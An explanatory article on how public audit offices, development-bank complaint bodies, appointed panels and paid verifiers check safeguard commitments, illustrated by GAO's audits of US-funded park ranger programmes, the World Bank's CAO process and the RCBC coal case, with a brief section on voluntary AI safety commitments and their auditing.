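# Independent audits of safeguard commitments made to funders and investors

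## What a safeguard commitment is and who checks it

A safeguard commitment is an organisation's promise to prevent specified harm to people or the environment, made to obtain or keep money or trust. Development banks require such promises from the governments and companies they finance, aid agencies from charities, and some lenders and bond buyers from firms. Since 2023 AI companies have made similar promises about the safety of their models, though mostly to governments and the public and without payment in return. Several kinds of outside body check whether organisations keep these promises: public audit offices, complaints offices, specially appointed panels and commercial verifiers. They use different evidence and answer to different people, so "independent audit" can mean quite different kinds of check.

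### A plan due in August 2022

The Virunga Foundation, a conservation organisation working in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, held an award from the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), then the US government's foreign aid agency. Part of the money supported park rangers. The award began in July 2019, and in April 2022 USAID added a requirement that the foundation submit a plan for protecting human rights in the ranger work by August of that year. The foundation submitted the plan in April 2023. *Wildlife Trafficking* (2024), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, gives these dates and lists the plan among several that were late.

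Plans of this type had to cover consultation with local communities, the position of Indigenous Peoples where a project affected them, human rights training for rangers, and a way for residents to report abuse. For Indigenous Peoples, USAID's guidance went beyond consultation and set a standard of free, prior and informed consent. This means the people affected must approve an activity before it begins, with full information about its likely effects and without pressure to agree.

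In this example, USAID is the funder, which supplies the money, and the foundation is the recipient, which receives it and carries out the activity. A funder that expects a financial return is usually called an investor. The safeguard commitment is the foundation's undertaking to produce the plan and do what it requires. USAID wrote such requirements into its environmental reviews, and its officials told GAO that they treated them as part of the award. The foundation therefore acquired this duty almost three years after the award began, as a condition of money it already had.

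A criterion is the written standard against which an auditor compares what happened. The August deadline is one, and it is very easy to check because the auditor only has to compare two dates. Whether villagers consented freely is much harder to establish. GAO also used broader criteria: the agencies' own policies, the terms of each award, an executive order on equity, and the federal standards for internal control, under which managers should use current, complete and timely information. A finding is the auditor's conclusion, supported by evidence, that somebody did or did not meet a criterion. GAO drew its evidence from award documents, monitoring reports, and interviews with officials, rangers and community members.

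### The chain of promises

In a report accompanying the appropriations law for 2020, a congressional committee directed USAID, the State Department and the Department of the Interior to write protections into their agreements with partner organisations, including community consultation and consent, training and monitoring of rangers, and grievance mechanisms. The agencies had previously relied mainly on vetting under the Leahy laws, which bar certain US assistance to a foreign security unit when credible information links it to a gross violation of human rights. Unlike vetting, which examines a unit's past, a safeguards plan covers future conduct, so someone has to promise it.

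The recipient makes promises to the funder, and the funder makes promises to whoever gave it money and authority to act, which is the legislature for an aid agency and the board for a development bank. Both also have obligations to the people who live where the work takes place, although those people rarely sign anything. A resident may see only a public notice about the arrangement. One photograph in GAO's report shows a Tanzanian village leader explaining a bulletin board that illustrates how to bring a grievance.

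Real chains are often more complicated than this. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS), part of the Interior Department, also funded ranger work, some of it with money from USAID. Under one legal form of transfer, FWS was responsible for that money and the programme it funded; under another, USAID was. By July 2023 the two agencies had moved all such awards to the form that leaves USAID responsible. An Interior memorandum of September 2020 cited concerns about inadequate monitoring inside FWS as the reason for the move. The change brought the awards under USAID's safeguard terms and meant that an auditor would hold USAID, rather than FWS, to account for the same parks.

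An organisation in the chain can also close. USAID officially closed on 1 July 2025, after the Trump administration had terminated more than 80 per cent of its programmes, according to bioGraphic's *The Future of Conservation Without U.S. Aid*. Exit is the end of the financial relationship through which a funder could press a recipient to act. A commitment to villagers may outlast exit, but the funder is no longer there to ask for progress reports.

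### What a finding means depends on the link

An audit may examine any link, and GAO examined the one between the agencies and Congress. It conducted a performance audit, which checks whether a programme or public body does what it should, as distinct from an audit of its accounts. The auditors reviewed 19 awards, seven from USAID and six each from FWS and the State Department, to assess how well the agencies had planned for and monitored the safeguards. GAO found that USAID had required plans for the safeguards but had not ensured that partners completed them on time. The Virunga Foundation and other recipients missed the dates, but the finding is about USAID, and GAO addressed its recommendations to the agencies.

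GAO did not try to establish whether any alleged abuse had occurred, because that was outside the scope of its review. A late plan shows that USAID lacked information it needed to judge whether protections were in place. It does not show that a ranger hurt anyone, just as receiving every plan on time would not have shown that the rangers behaved well. Mongabay (2024), an environmental news outlet, also reported only a risk that abuses could escape the agencies' notice. GAO cautions against generalising from the awards it reviewed to US ranger funding as a whole, since the auditors selected them by judgement, giving weight to larger sums and to places with earlier allegations.

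Reporting by journalists prompted GAO's audit. In 2019, BuzzFeed News reported that rangers at parks supported by the World Wildlife Fund had committed murder, rape and torture. Members of Congress from both parties then opened an investigation, according to the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats, and the request for the audit followed. The journalists had asked whether people had come to harm. Some years later, the auditors asked whether the agencies had a working system for preventing and detecting harm, which is also a reasonable question but one that has to be answered separately.

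If USAID had sent its own auditor to the Virunga Foundation, the auditor would have checked whether the foundation had kept its commitments to USAID by holding the training and opening the grievance channel described in its plan. A good result would not have shown whether residents trusted the channel enough to use it. An investigator who started from a resident's complaint would have to ask whether anyone was harmed and what caused it, and might find serious harm even if the project's paperwork was in perfect order.

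### From the Narmada dams to permanent complaint offices

The best-known bodies for examining a funder's own conduct grew out of a dispute in India. The World Bank had agreed to finance the Sardar Sarovar dam and irrigation projects on the Narmada River. In September 1992, opponents bought a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The same year, an independent review, the Morse Commission, concluded that the Bank had failed to comply with its own safeguard policies, with lasting damage to local communities and their environment. The World Bank Inspection Panel's anniversary history records that another 1992 report, the Wapenhans report, examined the overall quality of the Bank's loans and identified an "approval culture".

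The World Bank cancelled its Narmada loan in 1993. *Muddy waters*, a study of the Bank's internal struggle over the projects, reports that the Bank had never before ended an agreement on environmental or resettlement grounds, and that the decision followed nearly a decade of conflict between its board and management and between regional offices and headquarters. It names two lasting outcomes, wider disclosure of information and a permanent Inspection Panel. Eveline Herfkens, then the Dutch member of the Bank's board, said that after Narmada "there was no way to avoid the Inspection Panel" (quoted in World Bank Inspection Panel, 2018).

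The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, made it independent of the Bank's management and staff, and had it report directly to the board. The Panel's work begins with a complaint from people affected by a Bank-funded project. Under its *Mandate and Procedures*, the Panel decides whether the complaint is eligible and, where it sees grounds, investigates the Bank's compliance. So if a villager complains about a Bank-funded dam that a government is building, any finding will be about the Bank.

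The World Bank Group also has arms that deal with private companies. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) lends to and invests in them, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) insures investors against political risk. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which Devex dates to 1999, is their accountability mechanism, an office that takes complaints and reviews the institutions' own compliance. For two decades, the head of CAO reported to the World Bank Group's president, who also heads IFC and MIGA. In July 2021, a new policy had the head of CAO report to the two boards instead and set out a process for selecting that person. Day (2021) welcomed both changes in *New CAO Policy Comes Into Effect*, written on behalf of Accountability Counsel, an advocacy group that works on internationally financed projects. The policy also defines an active project as one that the board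 has approved and that IFC/MIGA have not yet exited.

### Four kinds of checker

The Morse Commission was a temporary panel that the Bank appointed to review its own project. The Inspection Panel and CAO are permanent offices that respond to complaints, and GAO is a public audit office. Financial markets also use paid verifiers, which are firms that a borrower or bond issuer hires to confirm what it reports to its lenders or investors. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, but individual cases vary.

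| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | What starts the work | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public audit office | The state, under statute | The public budget | A request from the legislature, a legal duty, or the office's own choice | The legislature and usually the public |
| Complaint body | The development bank, normally through its board | The bank | A complaint from people affected by a project | The bank's board |
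| Appointed panel | The organisation under review | The organisation under review | Usually public allegations | The organisation's leadership |
| Paid verifier | The borrower or bond issuer | The borrower or bond issuer | A term of the loan or bond, or a reporting date | The borrower or issuer, then its lenders or investors |

Only the public audit office is funded from outside the organisation it examines. The other three still have some value. A development bank pays for its complaint body, but people outside the bank bring the cases, and management cannot simply refuse to have an awkward project examined. An organisation that appoints a panel usually pays for it and writes its terms of reference, so the organisation has a say in which link the panel examines.

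### Promises by AI companies

A voluntary AI commitment is a public safety pledge that no law or contract obliged the company to make. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, trace the first major set to July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in 2024. Some developers make promises to the public in their own safety frameworks, which describe the risks they test for and what they will do at stated thresholds. In September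 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its stated purpose, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, is to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced systems.

Most of these promises went to governments or to the public, and the companies did not make them in exchange for money. They still meet the definition of a safeguard commitment because the companies made them in exchange for trust. No funder stands between the company and the public who could withhold a payment or demand a plan by a deadline, and whether anyone else could enforce the pledges is a separate legal question. The 2023 commitments also had no monitoring mechanism, as Wang and colleagues point out, and their wording gave an auditor little to check.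 In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Read literally, they required nothing of a company for a new model that was less powerful than the leading ones. By September the White House had changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

Under the 2026 accord, each company commits to running internal controls, having an internal team test them, hiring an independent external auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. On 3 December 2026, the signatories agreed with administration officials to hire their external auditors by the end of that month and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committees by 31 January 2027, according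 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by the company belongs with the paid verifiers in the last row of the table, except that no lender or investor is waiting for the report.

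## Performance audits by a public audit office

GAO's auditors follow published government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, whereas the 2026 AI accord leaves the audit method open. The latest revision, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), is required only for performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. GAO started both of its audits of US support for park rangers years before that date, so neither had to follow the revision.

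### The four parts of a finding

Under GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the standards on evidence and findings, auditors build a finding from up to four elements. The criterion may come from a law, a contract, a grant agreement or an accepted benchmark. The condition is the situation the auditors found. The cause explains the gap between the criterion and the condition, and the effect is the actual or potential consequence of that gap. Auditors need only the elements their objectives require. If a legislature asks how far an agency has carried out a law, the condition alone may answer the question.

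The cause is often the hardest element to establish, because poor performance can have several causes at once. Auditors may base their recommendations on the cause, so if they misidentify it, an agency could follow every recommendation and still perform poorly.

Evidence must be sufficient and appropriate. It is sufficient when there is enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, and appropriate when it is relevant, valid and reliable. A large volume of evidence does not make up for a lack of these qualities. GAO distinguishes physical evidence, which auditors observe themselves, from documents and testimony. It considers direct observation generally more reliable than indirect evidence, and evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party generally more reliable than evidence from the management under audit. It also considers testimony more reliable when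 people can speak freely than when someone may be intimidating them. When officials supply information, auditors should find out what those officials did to check it.

Auditors should not support a finding with evidence that fails these tests. They can look for corroboration, disclose the weakness, or narrow the audit so that they no longer need the evidence.

### The allegations and the 2020 audit

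For GAO's first audit of the ranger programmes, the House Committee on Natural Resources asked it to review how agencies protected human rights and how they monitored those protections. GAO began in September 2019, but the pandemic then stopped its staff from travelling, so *Combating Wildlife Trafficking* (2020) left out monitoring. It covered the mechanisms agencies used to keep US money from abusers, and how agencies and their partner organisations handled allegations.

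Those allegations went back to the mid-2000s and concerned parks in six countries in Central Africa and South Asia. In 2018, one non-governmental organisation interviewed 231 people living near Salonga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of these, 56 said rangers had physically abused them and 58 said rangers had destroyed their property. At Chitwan National Park in Nepal, residents alleged that rangers had tortured and killed a man in 2006. Rangers faced danger too, with an estimated 1,000 killed in the line of duty worldwide between 2004 and 2014.

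GAO staff interviewed officials and partner organisations in Washington, and those overseas by telephone, so much of the 2020 report relays what these people said. African Parks, which manages protected areas, had investigated a complaint that rangers at Odzala-Kokoua National Park in the Republic of the Congo forced a man to drink gasoline, and concluded that he drank it voluntarily. The Wildlife Conservation Society said that it had investigated eight allegations over ten years and found each one either false or appropriately resolved. GAO reported these conclusions but did not corroborate the underlying allegations. The report is a useful record of how organisations responded to accusations, but it is weak evidence of what rangers did because the organisations had a direct interest in the outcome.

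USAID sent staff to Tumba Lediima, another Congolese reserve, after a 2016 report of torture and rape there. They concluded that some of the allegations were inaccurate and that the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) had dealt adequately with the rest. According to a USAID official, the reserve dismissed two rangers. State Department officials told GAO that the press reports had surprised them, because they expected embassies and non-governmental organisations to report such allegations to them directly. In a later audit, GAO checked whether State had told its partners to do so.

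The 2020 report contained no recommendations.

### Nineteen awards

The second audit ran from January 2023 to July 2024 and examined monitoring, which GAO had earlier dropped. The auditors concentrated on awards in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Tanzania, the two countries they visited. Only one of the FWS awards they chose was in the DRC and only one of the State awards was in Tanzania, so they added FWS and State awards elsewhere in Africa.

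Auditing standards allow this kind of targeted selection when auditors have identified risk factors to guide it. The method is good at finding weaknesses where they would matter most, but it cannot show how common they are. For comparison, USAID counted 49 awards with ranger activities in Africa and Asia over fiscal years 2020 to 2022, FWS counted 56, and State counted 15.

USAID estimated that it had spent about $64 million on rangers over those three years, State about $26 million and FWS about $7 million. The agencies could only estimate this spending, which they did not readily track and which was usually part of larger conservation awards. USAID based its figures partly on the judgement of the staff who managed each award. The auditors considered the figures reliable enough for an approximate picture.

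For each award, one analyst read the documents and searched them for terms such as "human rights" and "grievance". A second analyst reviewed the conclusions, and the two settled any disagreements. During the fieldwork, GAO's staff also interviewed rangers, officials and community members who were available at the sites. Residents who feared the rangers might have stayed away or said little. This would be a serious flaw in an inquiry into abuse, but it matters less in an audit of how three agencies in Washington supervised their awards.

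Some awards did not mention safeguards in their reporting terms, so partners could not breach those terms by failing to report on safeguards. In those cases GAO used the federal standards for internal control, under which managers should compare actual performance with plans.

### Plans that arrived late

Six of the seven USAID awards required a safeguards plan. The seventh, an older award to the Jane Goodall Institute, did not.

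| Partner and country | Plan due | Plan received | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWF, Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2023 | February 2023 | Yes |
| Jane Goodall Institute, Tanzania | December 2023, after an extension | December 2023 | Yes |
| African Parks Network, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Central African Republic | 60 days after a requirement of September 2022 | May and June 2023 | No |
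| Wildlife Conservation Society, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 60 days after a requirement of September 2022 | May 2023 | No |
| Virunga Foundation, Democratic Republic of the Congo | August 2022 | April 2023 | No |
| Research Triangle Institute, Tanzania | September 2021 | June 2023, in draft | No |

GAO put the delays at about 6 to 21 months. USAID, as the funder, had some influence over who counted as late. The Jane Goodall Institute originally had 60 days from August 2023, but USAID agreed to move the deadline when the project started slowly, and the institute met the new one. WWF's plan, which covered Salonga, arrived eight months early.

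The longest delay illustrates the four parts of a finding. The Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a US research organisation, was working on wildlife corridors across Tanzania. The criterion came from USAID's environmental review of April 2021, which required a mitigation and monitoring plan that covered the human rights safeguards, and from RTI's contract, which required an initial version of that plan by September 2021. The condition was that RTI sent USAID a draft safeguards plan in June 2023 and completed it that October. GAO measured the 21-month delay from the deadline, but Mongabay counted it from the start of the project, which was three months earlier, in June 2021.

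The evidence on the cause was mixed. RTI's officials told GAO that they had not understood that the plan was compulsory, and that USAID's mission in Tanzania had only strongly encouraged them to write one. The mission provided records of meetings in March and December 2022 where it discussed the safeguard requirements with RTI and other partners. Both accounts may be honest. The contract contained the deadline but did not itself address human rights safeguards, which appeared only in the separate review, so a reader needed both documents to see the full requirement. USAID let each mission choose its own wording, and in April 2024 the Tanzania mission told GAO that it was amending the review to make the requirement clearer.

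GAO did not decide between the two accounts. It questioned whether USAID had done enough to make sure partners understood the requirement, and suggested clearer communication, guidance and follow-up. Kimberly Gianopoulos, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told Mongabay that if partners do not know an agency will follow up, "it's just not going to happen."

The potential effect GAO identified was that, without the plan, USAID could not judge in time whether RTI had suitable protections for work that might already be under way. GAO illustrated the danger with a case from July 2023, in which a village forest guard trained and supported by one of RTI's subpartners shot an unarmed herder during a joint patrol with government rangers in a forest reserve. The guard fired a warning shot and then hit the herder in the leg, and the herder died of his injuries. The subpartner said that government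 officers had supplied the weapons and that the guards lacked adequate training in their use.

The evidence does not establish that the deaths resulted from the missing plan. RTI had sent its draft the month before, and nobody can know whether an earlier plan would have changed the patrol. USAID told Mongabay that the grant had not directly funded the patrol and that the agency did not support the use of arms by such guards. GAO claimed only that deaths of this kind could occur where USAID lacked assurance about safeguards. The subpartner's officials added that some herders do not belong to the local villages or speak the local language, and that they fall outside the usual consultation and complaint processes. A standard safeguards plan might therefore have missed them even if it had been delivered on time.

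### Checks before the money was paid

FWS and State had a different weakness at the planning stage. Both were supposed to consider human rights risks before making an award, and GAO examined the information their reviewers had.

After the 2020 congressional directives, FWS created a pilot assessment of the risk of "abuse of power" for its directly funded awards in Africa. Reviewers had to answer questions about safeguards, but FWS's notices to applicants did not ask for the information they needed. The Southern Tanzania Elephant Program described its plans for consulting communities but not the other safeguards. FWS rated governance as a medium risk, which meant that its staff should have verified the protections. Staff recommended going ahead without verifying them, citing the organisation's long relationship and written agreement with a Tanzanian wildlife authority. The relevant parts of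 that agreement did not specifically address human rights safeguards.

GAO then visited the elephant programme and collected documents and testimony about its consultation, consent process, human rights training and grievance channel. The recipient apparently had far more safeguards in place than its funder, FWS, knew. GAO still faulted FWS's assessment because FWS had made its decision without this information.

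State asked applicants for safeguards plans, and four of the six State awards in the sample had them. The other two predated the requirement. But State had not told its reviewers what to look for, and for three of the four awards the score sheets and decision memos generally did not address human rights risks or safeguards. State had no review panel for the fourth award, to the Virunga Foundation, because no other organisation was eligible. Its selection memo set conditions for approval, such as a budget in the correct format, but did not address human rights risks. State's officials said that their panels reviewed the plans and would have recorded any inadequacy. The lack of comments in the files is consistent with that account, but also with reviewers having paid the plans little attention.

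### Monitoring reports without safeguards

A funder depends largely on periodic reports to learn whether an organisation has carried out its plans, but USAID required updates on safeguards in only two of the seven awards. The reports on those two were fairly detailed. The Wildlife Conservation Society's reports on the Okapi Wildlife Reserve, for instance, described extending suggestion boxes and a hotline to more villages, and gave the number, type and status of the complaints it had received. Reports on the Virunga Foundation's USAID award, which had no such requirement, covered the number of rangers trained and the advertising of a free telephone line, but did not give the number of complaints or describe the community consultation promised in the award.

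This contrast suggests that asking for information helps, although there are too few awards to prove it. RTI began reporting on safeguards in the second quarter of 2023, before its contract required it to.

None of State's four awards with safeguards plans required updates on the plans, but partners reported on safeguards under two of the awards anyway. The auditors read six quarterly reports for the Virunga Foundation's State award. Five generally did not address safeguards, and the other mentioned "recycled" human rights training without making clear whether it was for rangers or other staff. State's officials said they might hear about safeguards in telephone calls and on site visits, but the site visit report for Virunga did not address them either. The foundation was working in very difficult conditions. A later report described rebel control of parts of the park and a militia attack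 that killed two of the foundation's staff.

FWS required continued monitoring only for risks it had rated "high". Its officials said they did not want to burden less risky projects with unnecessary conditions. That is sensible if the ratings are sound, but GAO objected that FWS had made them with incomplete information and did not revise them. In 2022, journalists reported violent conflict and possible evictions of Maasai people in the region of northern Tanzania where the Frankfurt Zoological Society was working with FWS money. The society told FWS that the incidents had not occurred at sites supported by the award. FWS kept in touch informally but did not change its 2021 assessment.

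During fieldwork at Garamba National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GAO's staff also learned that African Parks had recently changed its grievance process because of concerns that the procedures did not work well and that residents could not easily use them. The reports to USAID that GAO reviewed, which ran to March 2023, had not covered these difficulties. The 2020 audit was conducted from Washington and by telephone, so it had little chance of finding similar problems.

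### Allegations that did not reach State

USAID generally required its partners to report allegations of abuse within 72 hours. State required its partners to report "significant problems" with an award but did not specify that these included accusations against rangers. The two awards that FWS funded directly used a similarly general phrase, "significant developments".

While collecting evidence from FWS, GAO learned of two allegations unknown to State's law enforcement bureau. One, from June 2022, concerned sexual exploitation and abuse by a ranger at Odzala-Kokoua, where State supported African Parks. The other, from March 2023, concerned sexual abuse by an employee at the Okapi reserve, where State supported the Wildlife Conservation Society. The bureau was also unaware of the herder's death in Tanzania. He died in a region where the bureau funded the Wildlife Conservation Society for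 similar work, but not at a site the bureau supported.

This is probably the strongest finding in the report, and it does not depend on whether the accused men were guilty. The criterion concerns whether an allegation was passed on, and GAO found that State did not have information that another federal agency held. GAO could therefore leave the accusations uninvestigated without weakening its conclusion. However, readers learn nothing about what happened to the alleged victims or whether anyone helped them.

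GAO attributed the gap to State's vague wording and recommended a clearer requirement, but the wording may not be the only cause. African Parks had its own policy of telling donors about allegations within 72 hours, and State's officials said that African Parks staff had failed to follow it. At Okapi, the officials blamed staff turnover. A clearer requirement would remove one excuse, but staff who overlook their employer's rule may also overlook a funder's. State also classed African Parks as a high-risk recipient and added conditions on safeguards to its award. These steps may do more to change behaviour than clearer wording.

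### Nine recommendations

GAO made nine recommendations, and all three agencies agreed with them. The table gives their status as GAO recorded it in March 2026.

| Agency | What GAO recommended | What the agency reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | Make sure that safeguards plans arrive by their deadlines | It planned to standardise its requirements | Open |
| USAID | Make sure that partners' monitoring reports cover safeguards | It planned to standardise reporting | Open |
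| FWS | Tell applicants what to submit on risks and safeguards | It put guidance in a notice of April 2024 and planned to make it standard | Open |
| FWS | Update its risk assessments periodically | It was developing new procedures | Open |
| FWS | Make sure that performance reports cover abuse risks and safeguards | It would add new terms to future awards | Open |
| FWS | Clarify the duty to report allegations | It would add new terms to future awards | Open |
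| State | Give guidance to the officials who review safeguards plans | It would consult other offices | Open |
| State | Make sure that partners' monitoring reports cover safeguards | It planned to add language to future awards | Open |
| State | Clarify the duty to report allegations | It added a clause to all new agreements, starting with those funded in September 2024 | Implemented |

State's bureau gave GAO documents showing the new clause, which requires recipients to report all allegations and grievances "in a timely manner." Unlike USAID's rule, the clause sets no deadline in hours. GAO closed the recommendation as fully implemented on evidence that the agreements contained the clause. Determining whether partners now report allegations sooner would require another review of the awards.

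Most of the remaining recommendations also ask agencies to improve their instructions and paperwork. John Knox, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment who had sat on WWF's review panel, told Mongabay that Congress should set human rights standards for all conservation funding and require effective monitoring, similar to a bill the House adopted in 2022. Such a law would give future auditors the same criterion for every award, instead of wording that varies between agencies and missions.

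In March 2026, GAO recorded that it was still monitoring USAID's efforts to carry out the two recommendations it had made to the agency, although USAID had officially closed eight months earlier. GAO did not mention the closure in its entries or name another agency that would take over the work. FWS can still close its recommendations by showing that its new terms are in use, but it is unclear who could do the same for USAID, because GAO addressed both recommendations to the head of that agency.

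## Investigations that start from a complaint

A complaints office has to examine the alleged harm more closely than GAO did, because its work begins when somebody says that a project has hurt them. GAO could show that an allegation had not reached the State Department without asking whether it was true. CAO, the complaints office for projects that IFC and MIGA support, follows a policy that IFC/MIGA adopted in 2021, which sets out each step and, for most steps, a time limit.

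### From complaint to investigation

Anyone who believes a project has harmed them, or may harm them, can write to CAO in any language and ask it to keep their identity confidential. They do not have to say which of IFC's rules they think the project broke. A farmer whose well has dried up, for example, only needs to describe the well and the project.

CAO first decides whether the complaint is eligible. The project must be active, the complaint must concern environmental or social effects, and the complainant must face actual or possible harm. CAO normally rejects complaints that arrive after IFC exits a project, but in exceptional circumstances it can accept one up to 15 months later. If the board has not yet approved the project, CAO passes the complaint to the board and management.

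Stricter conditions apply when IFC's money passes through a bank or fund. The complaint must concern the kind of lending that IFC supported, and the bank must have a material link to the business it finances. If IFC's contract limits its money to small-business loans, for instance, a complaint about the same bank's loan to a power company may be ineligible.

In the next step, assessment, CAO's staff meet the complainants, the company and IFC but do not judge who is right. The complainants and the company then choose between dispute resolution and CAO's compliance function. In dispute resolution, a mediator helps them negotiate, and CAO monitors any agreement. If either side declines dispute resolution, the complaint goes to compliance, so a company cannot prevent an investigation by refusing to talk. If talks break down, complainants can ask CAO to transfer the case to compliance. Dispute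 resolution may produce a practical remedy, such as a new well, but not a finding about IFC.

The compliance route opens with an appraisal, in which CAO decides whether an investigation is worthwhile. It applies three tests:

- There are preliminary signs of harm or potential harm.
- There are preliminary signs that IFC or MIGA may not have complied with its environmental and social policies.
- There is a plausible link between the alleged harm and the possible non-compliance.

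These tests are deliberately modest because CAO can reach firm conclusions only by investigating. CAO also considers whether management has already dealt with the problem. It can postpone its decision, typically for up to six months, if the alleged harm is limited and management has made specific commitments to address it.

| Step | Time limit | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 15 business days | Up to 20 business days if CAO needs clarification |
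| Assessment | 90 business days | Up to 30 business days if the two sides may settle |
| Appraisal | 45 business days | Up to 20 business days in exceptional circumstances |
| Draft investigation report | One year after CAO publishes the appraisal | None specified |
| Comments on the draft | 20 business days | None specified |
| Final investigation report | 20 business days | None specified |
| Management's report to the board | 50 business days | None specified |

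Without extensions or dispute resolution, these limits add up to a little under two years. The policy sets no overall limit for dispute resolution or for monitoring.

CAO can also open an appraisal without a complaint, at the request of its own head, the World Bank Group's president, the board or management. The permitted grounds include particularly severe harm and fear of reprisals that keeps people from complaining. CAO had this power before 2021 and used it in September 2020 to open a case about Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools in Kenya, according to the World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). That case has since gone through investigation and reached monitoring. Related complaints, about the investment firm Learn Capital, became eligible only in October 2023, so waiting for them would have delayed the start by three years.

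### What CAO may judge

An investigation establishes whether IFC followed its own environmental and social policies, and whether any failure to do so is related to harm. CAO does not rule on whether the company that received the money met the Performance Standards, IFC's requirements for its clients. CAO examines IFC's conduct because IFC undertook to review and supervise the project, and because CAO reports to the boards that oversee IFC. Those boards can instruct IFC's management but not a private company.

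CAO still has to examine the project, because it cannot judge IFC's supervision without knowing what there was to supervise. IFC's contracts must therefore give CAO access to clients' records and sites. If a factory has polluted a river for years, CAO may describe the pollution in detail, but its finding will be that IFC failed to notice it or to act. CAO also cannot rule on whether IFC's policies are good enough, so a complainant whose real objection is to a weak policy will not get a finding in their favour.

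CAO also may not use hindsight, so it considers the information available when IFC made each decision. If IFC staff approved a dam after a competent flood study, a later flood would not by itself make the approval non-compliant. This is fair to staff, who could otherwise be blamed for any bad outcome. However, it means people can suffer serious harm from a project without CAO finding that IFC did anything wrong.

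CAO relies on documents, interviews and observation, and needs enough relevant evidence to give its conclusions a reasonable basis, which is close to GAO's standard. IFC receives the draft report for comment. Complainants can also check the facts, although CAO only has to give them a table of the draft findings.

### The plan and what CAO can monitor

If CAO finds non-compliance and related harm, it makes recommendations, but IFC's management writes the action plan. Management must consult the complainants and the client, and the client must agree to any action that involves it. CAO and the complainants can comment on the plan before the board votes. If the plan leaves any finding unaddressed, management must explain why.

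CAO then monitors the actions in the plan, but does not follow up findings that have no matching action. The policy does not explain this restriction, but it makes some sense because an approved action gives CAO a criterion and a date, which a finding rejected by management does not. The drawback is that management can influence what CAO monitors by deciding what to put in the plan, subject to the board's approval.

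The effect is visible in older cases, where CAO still applies its 2013 guidelines. IFC disagreed with a finding about how its standard on Indigenous Peoples applied to tea estates in India, and did not commit to any action. CAO's *Compliance Monitoring Omnibus Case Report* (2026) keeps that finding open and rates IFC's response as neither implemented nor effective. Under the 2021 policy, CAO would have stopped monitoring the finding.

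CAO closes a case when IFC has effectively fulfilled the plan's substantive commitments. It can also close a case with an unfulfilled plan if, after discussions with management or the board, it sees no reasonable prospect of further action.

### Ten coal plants in the Philippines

IFC began investing in the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a Philippine bank, in 2011. It wanted to support financial inclusion and sustainability, and intended its money to help the bank lend more to households and small businesses. RCBC also financed ten coal-fired power plants and committed to finance another. In October 2017, communities near the plants complained to CAO with the support of three non-governmental organisations. They said RCBC had financed the plants without applying IFC's standards, and that this had harmed residents and contributed to climate change.

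In November 2021, CAO found that IFC had gone ten years without verifying that RCBC was running its environmental and social management system as planned or applying the Performance Standards to high-risk loans. CAO concluded that many of the alleged effects on communities had probably occurred and needed urgent assessment. It also found that IFC's weak supervision had contributed to RCBC financing plants without significant evidence that they would meet IFC's greenhouse gas requirements. All of these findings concern IFC, although other companies ran the plants and RCBC had lent them the money.

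In April 2022, the board approved a plan for IFC to help RCBC improve its management system, assess and reduce the harm from the plants, and study their emissions. RCBC agreed to the plan and committed to finance no more coal.

For the second part, IFC hired a consultant to compare each plant with the Performance Standards (a gap analysis). The consultant visited four plants and held 20 meetings with residents and other interested people. The ten reports listed 43 of the communities' concerns as caused or likely caused by the plants, and made 186 recommendations.

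RCBC rejected the consultant's methods and all the recommendations. It also opposed publishing the reports, citing data privacy law and confidentiality agreements, and refused IFC's offer to redact them. CAO found no evidence that anyone had carried out any of the recommendations. The complainants had contributed to the studies and reviewed draft summaries, but did not receive the final reports. A request for access under IFC's disclosure policy failed in October 2025, and the complainants' representatives appealed the following month.

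The emissions study did not take place because no plant agreed to participate. The complainants told CAO that several plants had initially been willing but withdrew over concerns about disclosure. In 2025, RCBC declined further help from IFC with the management system. It said that its own system was adequate and that its channels for public concerns had received no complaints since 2017.

IFC sold its shares in RCBC in January 2026 and told CAO that it did not expect to do anything more under the plan. CAO rated the first two parts partially implemented, the third not implemented, and all three not effective. CAO could have closed the case but kept it open to raise the matter with the board.

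More than eight years passed between the complaint and IFC's exit. IFC did much of what was within its control, but every remedy at the plants depended on companies that had no contract with CAO and, in most cases, none with IFC. IFC's influence came from its stake in RCBC, which it sold with the recommendations still outstanding. A threat to sell might have had little effect on a bank that was already refusing to cooperate. But the complainants said that IFC had not approached the plants' other owners, and they asked the World Bank to work with the Philippine government on health, resettlement and early closure of some plants. They pointed out that RCBC was helping to finance an arrangement to retire one of the ten plants by 2030.

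### How the rules protect CAO's independence

The 2021 policy makes CAO's head answerable to the boards and adds several other protections. Candidates must come from outside the World Bank Group unless they already work for CAO, and former staff must wait two years. A committee of two board members, two business representatives and two people from civil society draws up the shortlist and recommends finalists. The president, who leads management, still chooses which finalist to propose to the boards and so keeps some influence over the appointment.

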